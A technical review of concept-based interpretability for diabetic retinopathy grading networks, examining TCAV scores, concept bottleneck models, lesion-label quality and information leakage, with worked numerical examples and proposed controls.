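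*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) raised this objection to TCAV, using cars and roads as an example of concepts that often appear together. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes a demonstration in which vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green. The network learned to recognize the lines, but color still got a high TCAV score.

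### Does a trained classifier avoid the error?

The example used a mean-difference vector. A trained classifier can do better because it can learn that a1 adds little information once a2 is known. The size of the improvement depends on how cleanly the layer encodes hemorrhages.

Suppose a2 scatters around 0 and 1 with standard deviation σ. Given enough photographs, logistic regression assigns a1 a weight of 2 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 4.4 and a2 a weight of 1 ÷ σ². The table shows the resulting vectors.

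| Method and example sets | Concept vector | S(x) | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, unbalanced | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | 1 |
| Logistic regression, unbalanced, σ = 0.1 | (0.04, 1.00) | 0.04 | 1 |
| Logistic regression, unbalanced, σ = 0.5 | (0.74, 0.67) | 0.74 | 1 |
| Either method, balanced | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

When the layer encodes hemorrhages cleanly, the classifier removes most of the error. A support vector machine would find exactly (0, 1) if a2 marked hemorrhages without error and the sets included some eyes with only one of the two lesions. When the encoding is noisy, the classifier is worse than the mean difference because it also uses microaneurysms to predict which eyes have hemorrhages. Even the derivative of 0.04 produces a TCAV score of 1, since the score counts only signs.

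Small example sets reduce the classifier's advantage. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared the two kinds of vector for 148 everyday concepts. They were nearly identical with 10 training examples and clearly different with 50. But the classifier vectors still responded to context, such as sky for buildings and roads for cars.

Researchers disagree about which kind works better when concepts are correlated. Some recommend the mean difference as less vulnerable, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that it points toward a mixture of concepts when labels are correlated. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested both kinds on networks that diagnose skin cancer, and neither was reliable.

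They first removed every image with a visible microscope lens from the training set and trained a network on the rest. They then pasted lenses into 10% to 90% of the melanoma test images and no others, so the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The network couldn't have learned to rely on the lens, but its TCAV scores stayed high with both kinds of vector.

Rane and colleagues also tested a network that had learned to use the lens to some extent. They added a timestamp, which appeared in no training image, to test images with a lens. The total importance was divided among nine artifacts and nine diagnoses. With mean-difference vectors, the timestamp received about 9% of it. With classifier vectors, its share ranged from 0.5% to 11% as the correlation changed. An equal split would give each item 5.6%, so an irrelevant mark could score above average.

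Rane and colleagues assume that these marks have no true importance because they were absent from training, but an unfamiliar object can still change a network's output. The timestamp's unstable score is harder to explain this way, because the network stayed the same and only the test images changed.

Their alternative, ICON, analyzes all concepts together with the diagnosis. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among them and assigns any shared part to the one that contributes most. It gave both marks less than 1%. Because lesions define the retinopathy grade, ICON could wrongly assign variation that comes from a lesion to the grade itself. It can also underrate the weaker of two related lesions when the network uses both.

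### What balancing leaves in

Storås and Sundgaard balanced the other lesions between their positive and negative sets, which would have prevented the error in the worked example. But researchers can balance only what someone has annotated, and none of their four datasets outlines venous beading. Beading may therefore be more common in the photographs with hemorrhages or IRMA. If it is, and the network uses beading, hemorrhages and IRMA could score high even if the network does not use them.

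Balancing the presence of a lesion also doesn't balance its amount. Suppose half the photographs in each set have microaneurysms, but the affected eyes average 12 of them in the hemorrhage set and 4 in the other. If a1 is the number of microaneurysms divided by 20, its average is 0.3 in the hemorrhage set and 0.1 in the other. The vector becomes (0.20, 0.98), the derivative is 0.20, and hemorrhages again get a TCAV score of 1. Differences in overall severity cause the same problem, since eyes with one advanced lesion usually have more of the other lesions too.

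Differences between datasets are probably a smaller problem here. If each set of 45 photographs followed the make-up of the annotated data, FGADR would supply about 30 photographs to the set with hemorrhages and 30 to the set without, and DDR about 12 to each. The few others would come from the two small datasets. The match is less exact for microaneurysms and hard exudates, because all 81 IDRiD images contain both and can't serve as negative examples. Within a dataset, photographs with and without a lesion can still come from different cameras, for example if one hospital photographs sicker patients with its own equipment.

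For IRMA and neovascularization, whose examples all came from FGADR, the problem is that photographs with the lesion also tend to show more severe disease. By the international scale, the 49 photographs with new vessels should all be grade 4. Only about 13% of the other 1,793 FGADR photographs are grade 4, so a random set of 45 would include about 6. Unless balancing the other lesions changed this mix greatly, the neovascularization vector points from photographs of mostly lower grades toward photographs of grade 4.

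Training adjusts the last layer so that grade 4 eyes get a high grade 4 score. A vector that separates those eyes from the rest will usually raise the grade 4 score, whether the network relies on new vessels, bleeding into the vitreous or laser scars. This makes the high lesion score for neovascularization at grade 4 weaker evidence that the network uses new vessels.

As a remedy, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends taking all examples from one class. FGADR has at least 238 grade 4 photographs with no new vessels marked, enough for several negative sets. It also has at least 488 grade 3 photographs without IRMA.

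In diabetic retinopathy, however, this remedy creates a new imbalance, because the scale defines the grades by their lesions. A grade 4 eye without new vessels must have bleeding into the vitreous or in front of the retina. A grade 3 eye without IRMA must have definite venous beading in two quadrants or more than 20 hemorrhages in each of the four. The IRMA vector would then point toward IRMA and away from beading and heavy bleeding. A network that grades by hemorrhages could give IRMA a low score at grade 3 even if it also uses IRMA. A result would be more convincing if it held both with negatives from the same grade and with negatives from all grades.

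### Entangled vectors and contradictory layers

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built a synthetic dataset of colored, textured shapes. In one version, triangles were the only red shapes. A network trained on this version had to recognize striped triangles, whatever their color. Stripes and triangles got high TCAV scores, but so did red. In a version where every combination of color, shape and texture was equally common, only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers.

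The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use red. Perfect accuracy shows that the network didn't need red, but it could still have used red as extra evidence for a triangle. Showing it red squares would reveal whether it did. Similarly, a retinal network that can recognize severe disease without IRMA may still use IRMA when they are present.

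The vectors also contained information about what was absent. Each shape had only one color, so the vector for red partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes adjusting the vectors of correlated concepts until they are perpendicular. This worked well for inserting and removing single concepts in portraits, where beards and neckties often appear together. It would also help in the worked example, because microaneurysms and hemorrhages have separate activations there. But a real network may encode both partly as "small and red", and making their vectors perpendicular would then misrepresent the network.

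TCAV results also depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept "cross" raised a class's score in one layer and lowered it in another, although classifiers could recognize shapes in every layer with over 93% accuracy. They measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0, where half the layers point in each direction, to 1, where all agree. Agreement averaged 0.84 for the synthetic images and 0.87 for everyday photographs, but 23% of the individual values for the synthetic images and 14% of those for the photographs were 0.5 or lower.

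They also proved that a step along a vector in one layer can match a fixed step in a later layer for every image only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus, at most, a part that returns to the same value after each such step. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition. Two layers can therefore disagree without either being wrong, since each may encode a different aspect of the concept. But a score from a single layer, such as the one Storås and Sundgaard used, doesn't describe the whole network.

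A concept vector can also encode where the concept appears in the example images. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on the left, the vector represented stripes on the left. It got a high score for the class "striped triangles on the left", whereas the vector for stripes on the right often had no significant effect. In retinal photographs, the optic disc is on opposite sides for left and right eyes, and new vessels often grow on it. If most examples of neovascularization show right eyes, the vector may represent new vessels on one side of the photograph. Randomly flipping the example photographs reduces this bias.

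The most worrying result for medical use comes from a melanoma network with an AUC of 0.91. With random negative examples, classifiers for medical concepts such as irregular streaks were only 50% to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negative examples were images that doctors had labeled as lacking the concept. But with these examples, regular and irregular vascular structures, which have opposite meanings, were more similar to each other than to any other concept.

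Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores, but many of the scores were consistent across layers and agreed with medical expectations. Vectors that don't represent their concepts can therefore produce a medically plausible ranking. This means the good match between Storås and Sundgaard's ranking and the grading scale doesn't by itself show that their vectors are valid.

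### Signs, sizes and significance

After the layer that Storås and Sundgaard used, only normalization, rectification (setting negative values to zero), averaging over the 19 by 19 grid and a linear layer remain in the standard design. The derivative for a grade's score is then

S(x) = (1 ÷ 361) × Σ w_c · s_c · g_cp(x) · v_cp

where the sum runs over all channels c and grid cells p. The output weight w_c, the normalization factor s_c and the concept vector's entry v_cp are the same for every photograph. Only g_cp(x) varies. It is 1 if the normalized activation in that cell is positive and 0 if it isn't.

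Suppose there are two channels and one grid cell, the products of w and s are 2 and −1, and the vector is (0.6, 0.8). Ignoring the division by 361, the derivative is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 when both channels are active, 1.2 when only the first is active and −0.8 when only the second is. Doubling all the normalized activations changes none of these values. A TCAV score at this layer can therefore differ between photographs only because different cells are active, not because a lesion activates them more strongly.

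*α-TCAV* partly addresses the problem by replacing each yes-or-no count with the probability that the derivative is positive, given the uncertainty of the vector. If a derivative of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.2, it counts as 0.69 instead of 1. This makes borderline results more stable. But the standard error shrinks with more example photographs, and even a tiny positive derivative eventually counts as nearly 1. The score measures confidence in the direction of an effect, so the unused hemorrhages in the worked example would still score close to 1.

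Storås and Sundgaard ran 24 tests (six lesions at four grades) at p < 0.05 without correcting for multiple testing. If no lesion had any effect, these tests would produce 1.2 false positives on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%, but they are not quite independent because the same vectors are used for all four grades. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would lower the threshold to about 0.002.

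Such a correction would remove some chance results. It wouldn't help with correlated lesions, because they affect the vector systematically, and with enough repetitions that effect is significant at any threshold.

### The case for trusting the scores

The best evidence for TCAV is the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which the scores tracked how much each network relied on the picture. In one of the four training sets, the caption always matched the picture, but TCAV still correctly ranked the picture above the caption for cabs.

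It could do so because Kim and colleagues separated the two in the example sets. They defined the caption concept by keeping the caption and randomly shuffling all other pixels. Correlation in the training data therefore doesn't invalidate the score if the examples used to compute the vector are free of it. Such examples are hard to obtain for IRMA, because they would have to be photographs that show IRMA without the other signs of advanced disease.

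The alternatives can also be worse. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people attribution maps for two of the networks. These heatmaps estimate how much each image region contributed to an output. People correctly judged from the maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more in only 52% of cases, about as often as by guessing.

Defenders can also point out that surprising scores have matched real grading errors. This happened with the combined concept of hemorrhages and microaneurysms in Kim and colleagues' network, and with IRMA in Storås and Sundgaard's.

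These matches make the scores useful for finding possible causes of errors, but they don't confirm the causes. Photographs with hemorrhages come mostly from eyes of grade 2 or higher, so the hemorrhage vector partly represents "grade 2 or higher". If a network confuses grades 1 and 2 for any reason, such as inconsistent training labels, that vector may raise the scores for both. The same pattern of scores and errors would then appear even if the network didn't use hemorrhages.

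### Controls for a credible lesion score

A researcher who wants to claim that a grading network uses a lesion could add these checks:

- Report how accurately the lesion classifier works on photographs of new patients, preferably from another dataset. If its accuracy is near 50%, its TCAV score has no clear meaning.
- Check what else the vector detects. In the worked example, the unbalanced hemorrhage vector also separates eyes with microaneurysms from eyes without them. The same check can cover the other lesions, the grade, the side of the eye and the camera.
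- Match the example sets for the number and area of other lesions, and have an ophthalmologist label venous beading in them. With only 90 photographs per comparison, this is a modest amount of work.
- Include a dummy concept. Following Rane and colleagues, one could add a small timestamp to test photographs with hemorrhages, after confirming that it doesn't change the network's output. If the timestamp gets a high TCAV score, the procedure produces false positives.
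- Repeat the analysis in several layers with different positive and negative examples, compare the scores with those of random vectors and correct for the number of tests.
- Report the size of the derivatives, and compare them between neighboring grades.
- Test whether the network's output still varies with the lesion among eyes with the same grade and the same other lesions. Rane and colleagues did a similar test on a network that estimates age from brain scans. Apart from age, employment status was the easiest variable to predict from the output, but it had no significant link to the output once they accounted for age and seven other variables.
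- Change the lesion in the photograph, either by removing it through inpainting (filling the area with plausible healthy retina) or by adding it. Hassanpour and colleagues propose counting how many photographs change class after the addition, and a patch of healthy retina can serve as the control.

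## Can a network be made to grade through its lesion predictions?

TCAV examines a network after training, and nothing guarantees that the network uses lesions at all. A lesion bottleneck model is built to first predict which lesions a photograph shows, then compute the grade from those predictions alone. However, a prediction labeled "hemorrhages" may still carry information about things other than hemorrhages.

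### From image to lesions to grade

The standard version of the method comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The model has two parts. The first, g, turns a photograph x into a list ĉ with one prediction per lesion. The second, f, turns that list into a grade ŷ:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Researchers can turn almost any network into a bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per lesion and training each unit to match the label for its lesion. The training photographs therefore need both a grade and lesion labels, but the trained network needs only the photograph.

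Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. L_Y is the error in the grade y, L_C is the error in a lesion prediction, and c is the list of true lesion labels.

- Independent training fits g to the lesion labels and fits f to the true labels, by minimizing the sum of L_Y(f(c), y) over the training images.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way but fits f to the predictions of g, by minimizing the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
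- Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimizing the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c).

The constant λ sets how much lesion errors count. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary grading network whose middle layer doesn't need to match any lesion. A very large λ gives nearly the same result as sequential training.

The bottleneck can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't always. Koh and colleagues trained networks to predict ten findings, such as bone spurs, from knee X-rays, and then to predict the severity of arthritis from those findings. The typical error was 0.418 with joint or sequential training and 0.441 for an ordinary network. In identifying 200 bird species, the error rate was 17.5% for an ordinary network, 19.9% with joint training and 24.3% with sequential training.

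### Correcting a lesion by hand

In test-time intervention, a doctor who notices that the model missed a lesion can correct that prediction, and f then recomputes the grade. If S is the set of corrected lesions, the new list contains the true value c_j for every lesion j in S and the prediction ĉ_j for the others.

Suppose f chooses grade 4 over grade 3 whenever 4 × (neovascularization) − 2 is positive. With a predicted value of 0.2, the result is −1.2 and the model outputs grade 3. If a doctor sets the value to 1, the result is 2 and the grade changes to 4.

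In practice, f often takes unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so a doctor can't correct a finding by entering 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues instead replaced the score with the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in the training data. On the knee X-rays, where f accepted true values directly, correcting just two findings reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with a very small λ, whose middle layer no longer closely matched the findings it was named after, entering the true findings slightly increased the error.

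A successful correction proves that the grade depends on the unit labeled "hemorrhages". Because the correction bypasses g, it doesn't test whether that unit responds to hemorrhages in the photograph.

### A bottleneck for diabetic retinopathy

Storås and Sundgaard built sequential bottleneck models to compare with their TCAV results. They took the weights of their grading network, trained them further to predict lesions, and fitted a logistic regression that computes the grade from the lesion scores. Only FGADR has both grades and labels for all six lesions, so they trained the six-lesion model on FGADR alone. For a second model, they left out IRMA and neovascularization, which let them add the lesion labels of DDR, IDRiD and DIARETDB1.

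The table compares both models with the unrestricted grading network. The combined test set draws on all four datasets that the grading network was trained on.

| Model | Combined test set: accuracy | Combined test set: balanced accuracy | FGADR test set: accuracy | FGADR test set: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 81.2% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Bottleneck, four lesions | 71.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
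| Bottleneck, six lesions | 24.8% | 39.9% | 55.0% | 56.0% |

On FGADR, the six-lesion model matched the unrestricted network in balanced accuracy, but its ordinary accuracy was almost 12 points lower. On the combined test set, its accuracy fell to 24.8%.

Most of that drop in accuracy must come from misgraded healthy eyes. Healthy eyes make up about 68% of the four datasets, so calling every eye healthy would be about 68% accurate. If the test set has the same mix, an accuracy of 24.8% means the model recognized at most 37% of the healthy eyes (0.248 ÷ 0.678). FGADR gives a model few healthy eyes to learn from, since only 101 of its 1,842 images have grade 0.

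Storås and Sundgaard attribute the failure to limited training data. The four-lesion model's results support this, because it was trained on more varied photographs and lost far less accuracy. The collapse is therefore mainly evidence of the limits of training on FGADR alone. But even the four-lesion model's balanced accuracy was 17.5 points below the unrestricted network's, which is a large loss to accept for an explanation.

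Storås and Sundgaard think the four-lesion model graded FGADR less well because it did not include IRMA and neovascularization. This makes medical sense, but the difference in accuracy is only 2.1 points, or about four images.

### What the corrections achieved

Storås and Sundgaard then replaced every wrong lesion prediction with the 1st or 99th percentile of its training scores. On the full FGADR test set, this raised balanced accuracy from 56.0% to 59.0% but lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 54.0%. When they corrected lesion predictions only for images the model had misgraded, balanced accuracy rose to 69.4% and accuracy to 64.6%.

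The second result, 69.4%, must describe the full test set after corrections to the misclassified images only, although the caption describes it as covering the misclassified images. The balanced accuracy before any correction is 56.0%, exactly as on the full test set, but it would be zero if only misclassified images were included.

The percentages fit a test set of 189 images.

| Corrections | Correctly graded images | Accuracy |
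|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 55.0% |
| Misgraded images only | 122 | 64.6% |
| All images | 102 | 54.0% |

Correcting the 85 misgraded images fixed 18 of them. If both experiments changed the same lesions, correcting the other 104 images must have made 20 correct grades wrong. A clinic can't avoid this harm by correcting only the misgraded images, because finding them requires knowing the true grades. The 59.0% is therefore the better estimate of what a doctor's corrections would achieve.

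Correcting a lesion prediction to its true label can make a correct grade wrong when the label set omits the lesion that determines the grade. Most grade 4 images in FGADR have no neovascularization marked. Suppose the model predicts neovascularization in one of these images because of bleeding into the vitreous. The prediction is wrong but leads to the correct grade, and correcting it to "absent" can lower the grade to 3.

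The training method may also have contributed. In a sequential model, f learns from predicted scores, so a list full of extreme values is unlike its training data. Koh and colleagues found that independent models, whose second part learns from true labels, did best once all findings were corrected, though slightly worse without corrections.

### Why six yes-or-no labels can't reproduce the scale

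Perfect lesion predictions would not solve the problem either, because yes-or-no labels leave out the lesion counts and quadrants used in the international scale. These four invented eyes all have the same labels, with microaneurysms and intraretinal hemorrhages present and the other four lesions absent.

| Eye | What it shows besides microaneurysms | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 hemorrhages in each quadrant | 2 |
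| B | 25 hemorrhages in each quadrant | 3 |
| C | 5 hemorrhages in each quadrant, definite venous beading in two | 3 |
| D | 5 hemorrhages in each quadrant, bleeding into the vitreous | 4 |

Since f receives the same list for all four eyes, it must give them the same grade. The highest accuracy that any f can reach from the true labels is

best accuracy = Σ P(c) · max P(y | c)

where the sum runs over all lists of labels c, and the maximum is the share of the most common grade among eyes with that list. If 60 of 100 eyes with one list have grade 2 and the other 40 have grade 3, then 60% is the limit for those eyes.

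Finer labels would raise this limit. The number of hemorrhages in each quadrant, the number of quadrants with beading, the prominence of IRMA, and the two signs of proliferative disease would together cover nearly everything the scale uses. The knee findings show the benefit of such detail, because radiologists rate them by degree. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured an error of only 0.16 when they predicted the arthritis grade from the true values of all ten findings, and 0.42 to 0.44 when they used predicted values.

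### A transformer and a lesion graph

Later retinal models improved the network but mostly kept the yes-or-no lesion labels. *CLAT* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced a concept-based lesion-aware transformer. A transformer divides an image into patches and can combine information from distant ones, which suits lesions scattered over the retina. The software can produce heatmaps and automatically correct the lesion predictions. For the DDR and FGADR datasets, Wen and colleagues counted a lesion as present whenever the dataset contained an outline for it, so an image with one hemorrhage gets the same label as an image with a hundred.

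Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Guided Graph Concept Reasoning for Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*, wanted a model that uses the links between lesions. Their VLM-GCR predicts hard exudates, soft exudates, hemorrhages, microaneurysms, vitreous hemorrhage and vitreous opacity. It computes the grade in five steps:

1. An image network extracts features from a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.
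2. An auxiliary classifier estimates a probability Â_k for each grade k directly from these features.
3. The model combines tables of how often two lesions occur together. Each grade has its own table M(k), and the mixture for the photograph is M = Σ Â_k · M(k).
4. Each lesion has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in this photograph. In three rounds, the embeddings exchange information, and lesions that often occur together according to M exchange more.
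5. A classifier predicts the probability α_i of each lesion i from its embedding. The model then mixes a "present" and an "absent" version of the embedding, α_i · Z_i⁺ + (1 − α_i) · Z_i⁻, and computes the final grade from all the mixtures.

Xu and colleagues compared VLM-GCR with other models on two datasets. They used 2,334 DDR images with lesion labels, a fifth of them for testing. They trained and validated on 25,848 MFIDDR images, in which ophthalmologists labeled lesions for the study, and tested on another 8,604. The multi-task network in the table predicts lesions and grade in parallel, so its grade isn't computed from the lesion predictions. The F1 score is averaged over the grades, which keeps common grades from dominating.

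| Model | DDR: accuracy | DDR: AUC | DDR: F1 | MFIDDR: accuracy | MFIDDR: AUC | MFIDDR: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task network | 81.3% | 0.935 | 71.4% | 73.7% | 0.873 | 55.2% |
| Plain bottleneck | 80.8% | 0.931 | 67.8% | 73.0% | 0.862 | 55.9% |
| CLAT | 82.3% | 0.941 | 72.2% | 74.3% | 0.878 | 56.1% |
| VLM-GCR | 83.1% | 0.947 | 73.6% | 75.5% | 0.889 | 56.8% |

VLM-GCR was the most accurate on both datasets, but its lead was modest. On DDR it beat the plain bottleneck by 2.3 points, or about 11 test images, and accuracy varied by 0.7 to 1.4 points between training runs. The MFIDDR result is more reliable because a similar difference there amounts to about 210 images. The plain bottleneck was almost as accurate as the multi-task network on both datasets, so a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy as much as it did for Storås and Sundgaard.

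The six lesions don't include IRMA, venous beading or neovascularization, which decide many of the upper grades, and microaneurysms are barely visible at 224 pixels. The model's high accuracy may therefore depend on lesions that accompany the missing ones, or on information that isn't about the named lesions.

### The grade comes before the lesions

In VLM-GCR, such information can reach the final grade. The auxiliary grade determines the mixture M, which influences the lesion predictions from which the model computes the final grade.

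Suppose hemorrhages and soft exudates occur together in 20% of moderate eyes and 60% of severe eyes. If the auxiliary classifier assigns a probability of 75% to moderate disease and 25% to severe disease, the link between the two lesions has a weight of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30. Swapping the two probabilities raises the weight to 0.50. The model's initial estimate of the grade can therefore change its prediction for soft exudates in the same photograph.

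An explanation such as "severe, because of soft exudates" may therefore be circular. Xu and colleagues present this feedback as an advantage. When they entered the correct grade by hand, the lesion predictions improved. This helps a doctor who wants the best list of lesions. Doctors may also look harder for soft exudates in an eye with many other lesions. But the experiment also shows that the lesion predictions depend on the grade.

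The model is nearly as accurate without the feedback. When Xu and colleagues made the links independent of the grade, the AUC on DDR fell from 0.947 to 0.941 for grading and from 0.935 to 0.925 for lesions. Without the graph, the AUCs were 0.936 and 0.922. The version with fixed links graded better than the plain bottleneck and avoids this particular circularity, so it seems the better choice where the explanation matters.

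Correcting the lesion predictions doesn't fully remove the circularity either, because a corrected lesion can still contain information from the original grade. Setting a lesion's probability to 1 selects its "present" embedding, but the model computed that embedding from the photograph with help from the auxiliary grade. Xu and colleagues report that grading improved as they corrected more lesions, but this doesn't show that the corrections removed that information.

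### Lesion labels written by language models

Human lesion labels are expensive, so Xu and colleagues also trained a version without them. They gave each training photograph, with a prompt based on its grade, to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models that process images and text. A separate network outlined possible lesions. Small classifiers turned the three models' outputs into lesion scores, and a weighted combination of these scores produced the final labels. GPT-4.1 also supplied the estimates of how often lesions occur together at each grade.

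Putting the grade in the prompt undermines the labels as independent evidence. A language model that receives the word "severe" can list hemorrhages and exudates from medical texts without detecting them in the photograph. In the extreme case, every severe eye gets the same list, and a network trained on these labels learns to predict the grade in place of each of the six lesions. Xu and colleagues found that labels from a single language model were prone to hallucination, so they combined several sources.

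Merging the sources with learned weights raised the AUC for lesions on DDR to 0.897, from 0.821 without the weights. Human labels gave 0.935. For grading, the AUC was 0.932 without annotations and 0.947 with them.

A high lesion AUC is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because 45% of the DDR images show healthy eyes. If a lesion appears in half of the diseased eyes and in no healthy ones, a score that only separates healthy from diseased eyes would reach an AUC of 0.81 for that lesion. Measuring the AUC among eyes of the same grade would show how much the predictions add to the grade. Repeating the labeling with prompts that omit the grade would also be worthwhile.

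Other eye researchers have used language models in ways that carry more or less of this risk. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*, used dye photographs and ultrasound from 750 patients to distinguish three types of tumor in the choroid, the layer of vessels beneath the retina. GPT-4 extracted findings from the reports of 97 patients, and two senior ophthalmologists corrected the list, leaving 103 findings. Their model measures how well an image matches a concept vector for each finding and computes the diagnosis from these scores.

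Its F1 score was 91.0%, against 89.2% for an unrestricted network. The confidence intervals overlap, so the result shows that any loss in performance from the bottleneck was small, but it doesn't establish an improvement. The labels come from a better source than in VLM-GCR because they are based on doctors' descriptions of the individual patient. Still, a doctor who already suspects melanoma may describe the images in ways that fit that diagnosis.

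In *Interpretable Few-Shot Retinal Disease Diagnosis with Concept-Guided Prompting of Vision-Language Models*, Mehta, Jiang and colleagues (2025) covered many more diseases with fundus photographs. They asked GPT models for the typical signs of each disease, kept those that recurred across several answers, and had ophthalmologists check them. This produced 77 concepts for 29 diseases in one dataset and 119 for 46 diseases in another. With 16 training examples per disease, the concepts improved mean average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks the correct diseases, by about 5.8%.

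The ophthalmologists checked whether a sign belongs to a disease, not whether a particular eye has it. The training targets appear to be derived from the disease label. If so, a photograph of diabetic retinopathy would be labeled with microaneurysms, hemorrhages and hard exudates even if the eye has only microaneurysms. The concepts can help a network learn rare diseases, but its concept predictions would then mostly repeat the diagnosis.

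### Leakage

Even with careful human labels, a lesion prediction can carry information about the grade that is not information about that lesion. This is called leakage. For instance, the hemorrhage score might rise slightly whenever a photograph shows laser scars. The prediction would still be accurate for hemorrhages, but f could use the small differences to identify treated eyes.

Margeloiu and colleagues found strong evidence of leakage in bottleneck models trained on the knee X-rays. They trained models with a single finding and compared them with a model given that finding's true value. A model that learns only the finding shouldn't do much better than one that is given it. The table shows the prediction errors for two of the ten findings.

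| Model | Finding 1 only | Finding 10 only | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

With joint training, finding 10 alone gave almost as low an error as all ten findings, although its true value is a weak predictor of the grade. The unit named after it had become a general severity score. Independent and sequential training stayed much closer to the true values, probably because their lesion training does not reward encoding information about the grade.

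*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains that even accurate concepts can leak, and that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly harm a model's performance. Storås and Sundgaard report that the bottleneck in their six-lesion model identifies 86% of lesions correctly, but this doesn't rule out leakage.

### Why lesion probabilities invite it

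A probability between 0 and 1 has room for far more information than a yes-or-no label. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the surplus as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the grade, measured in bits. The formula compares this uncertainty given only the yes-or-no labels c with the uncertainty given both c and the probabilities ĉ.

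In the earlier example of 100 eyes with identical labels, 60 are grade 2 and 40 are grade 3, so the labels leave 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the grade. If the hemorrhage probability exceeds 0.9 in 32 of the grade 3 eyes and only 6 of the grade 2 eyes, a rule that assigns grade 3 above 0.9 and grade 2 otherwise is right for 86 eyes, compared with 60 when every eye is assigned grade 2. Knowing whether the probability exceeds 0.9 reduces the uncertainty to 0.58 bits, so the leakage is 0.39 bits.

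In this example the extra information could be medically sound. The number of hemorrhages is part of the grading scale, and eyes with many hemorrhages tend to get higher probabilities because they are easier to recognize than eyes with one. But the 0.39 bits could also come from laser scars or a clinic's camera. The formula can't distinguish these sources, because the label records only whether hemorrhages are present. A doctor who reads "hemorrhages: 95%" can't distinguish them either, and will probably take the number as the model's certainty that hemorrhages are present.

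Several properties of retinal models encourage leakage. Their lesion lists are incomplete, so joint training rewards any unit that picks up unlisted signs such as beading or new vessels. Lesions also occur together, so one lesion's score can carry information about another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) calls this interconcept leakage and notes that it can help a model correct its own errors. In the models by Storås and Sundgaard, the lesion predictor also started from the weights of a grading network, so its features contained information about the grade before it learned any lesion labels.

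Embeddings leave even more room for leakage than probabilities do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more information about the answer a predicted concept carries than its true value does, and found 0.052 for a plain bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which uses "present" and "absent" embeddings as VLM-GCR does. The comparison used one training run and no retinal images, but it agrees with *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which argues that embeddings tend to amplify leakage.

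A low leakage score doesn't guarantee a good explanation, though. An energy-based model scored only 0.002 in the same comparison because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that would suit retinal models well, which is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so a model that works only through its concepts should do no better than chance. In the paper's experiments, a bottleneck with continuous concept scores and no human concept labels leaked strongly. Xu and colleagues report no leakage test for VLM-GCR. If it were retrained with shuffled lesion labels, any remaining ability to separate the grades would show how much its embeddings and auxiliary grade contribute on their own.

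### Can one stop the leakage, or live with it?

The strictest way to prevent leakage is to round every lesion probability to 0 or 1 before computing the grade. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* considers such hard concepts free of leakage by definition if the lesion predictor is trained without using the grade.

Rounding removes the small differences between probabilities, but I think hard predictions can still carry extra information about the grade, because their errors can depend on it. If a model marks neovascularization in every eye with bleeding into the vitreous, its 0s and 1s convey more about the grade than the true labels do. Hard concepts also bring back the accuracy limit of yes-or-no labels, so they work best with counts and a more complete list of lesions.

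Another approach adds a side channel that carries the missing information from the image to the grade without passing through the named lesions. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes this remedy and a similar one that adds unnamed concepts to the bottleneck. The lesion units are then less likely to carry extra information, but the explanation covers only part of the grade. Koh and colleagues also warn that a single concept can no longer be corrected cleanly, because the side channel may carry information about the same concept.

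*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that information beyond the concepts can be worth having when the concepts are incomplete, since restricting a model to them can greatly reduce its accuracy. The argument is serious in retinopathy grading because a model limited to six yes-or-no labels must misgrade many eyes, and a doctor may prefer a more accurate grade with a partial explanation.

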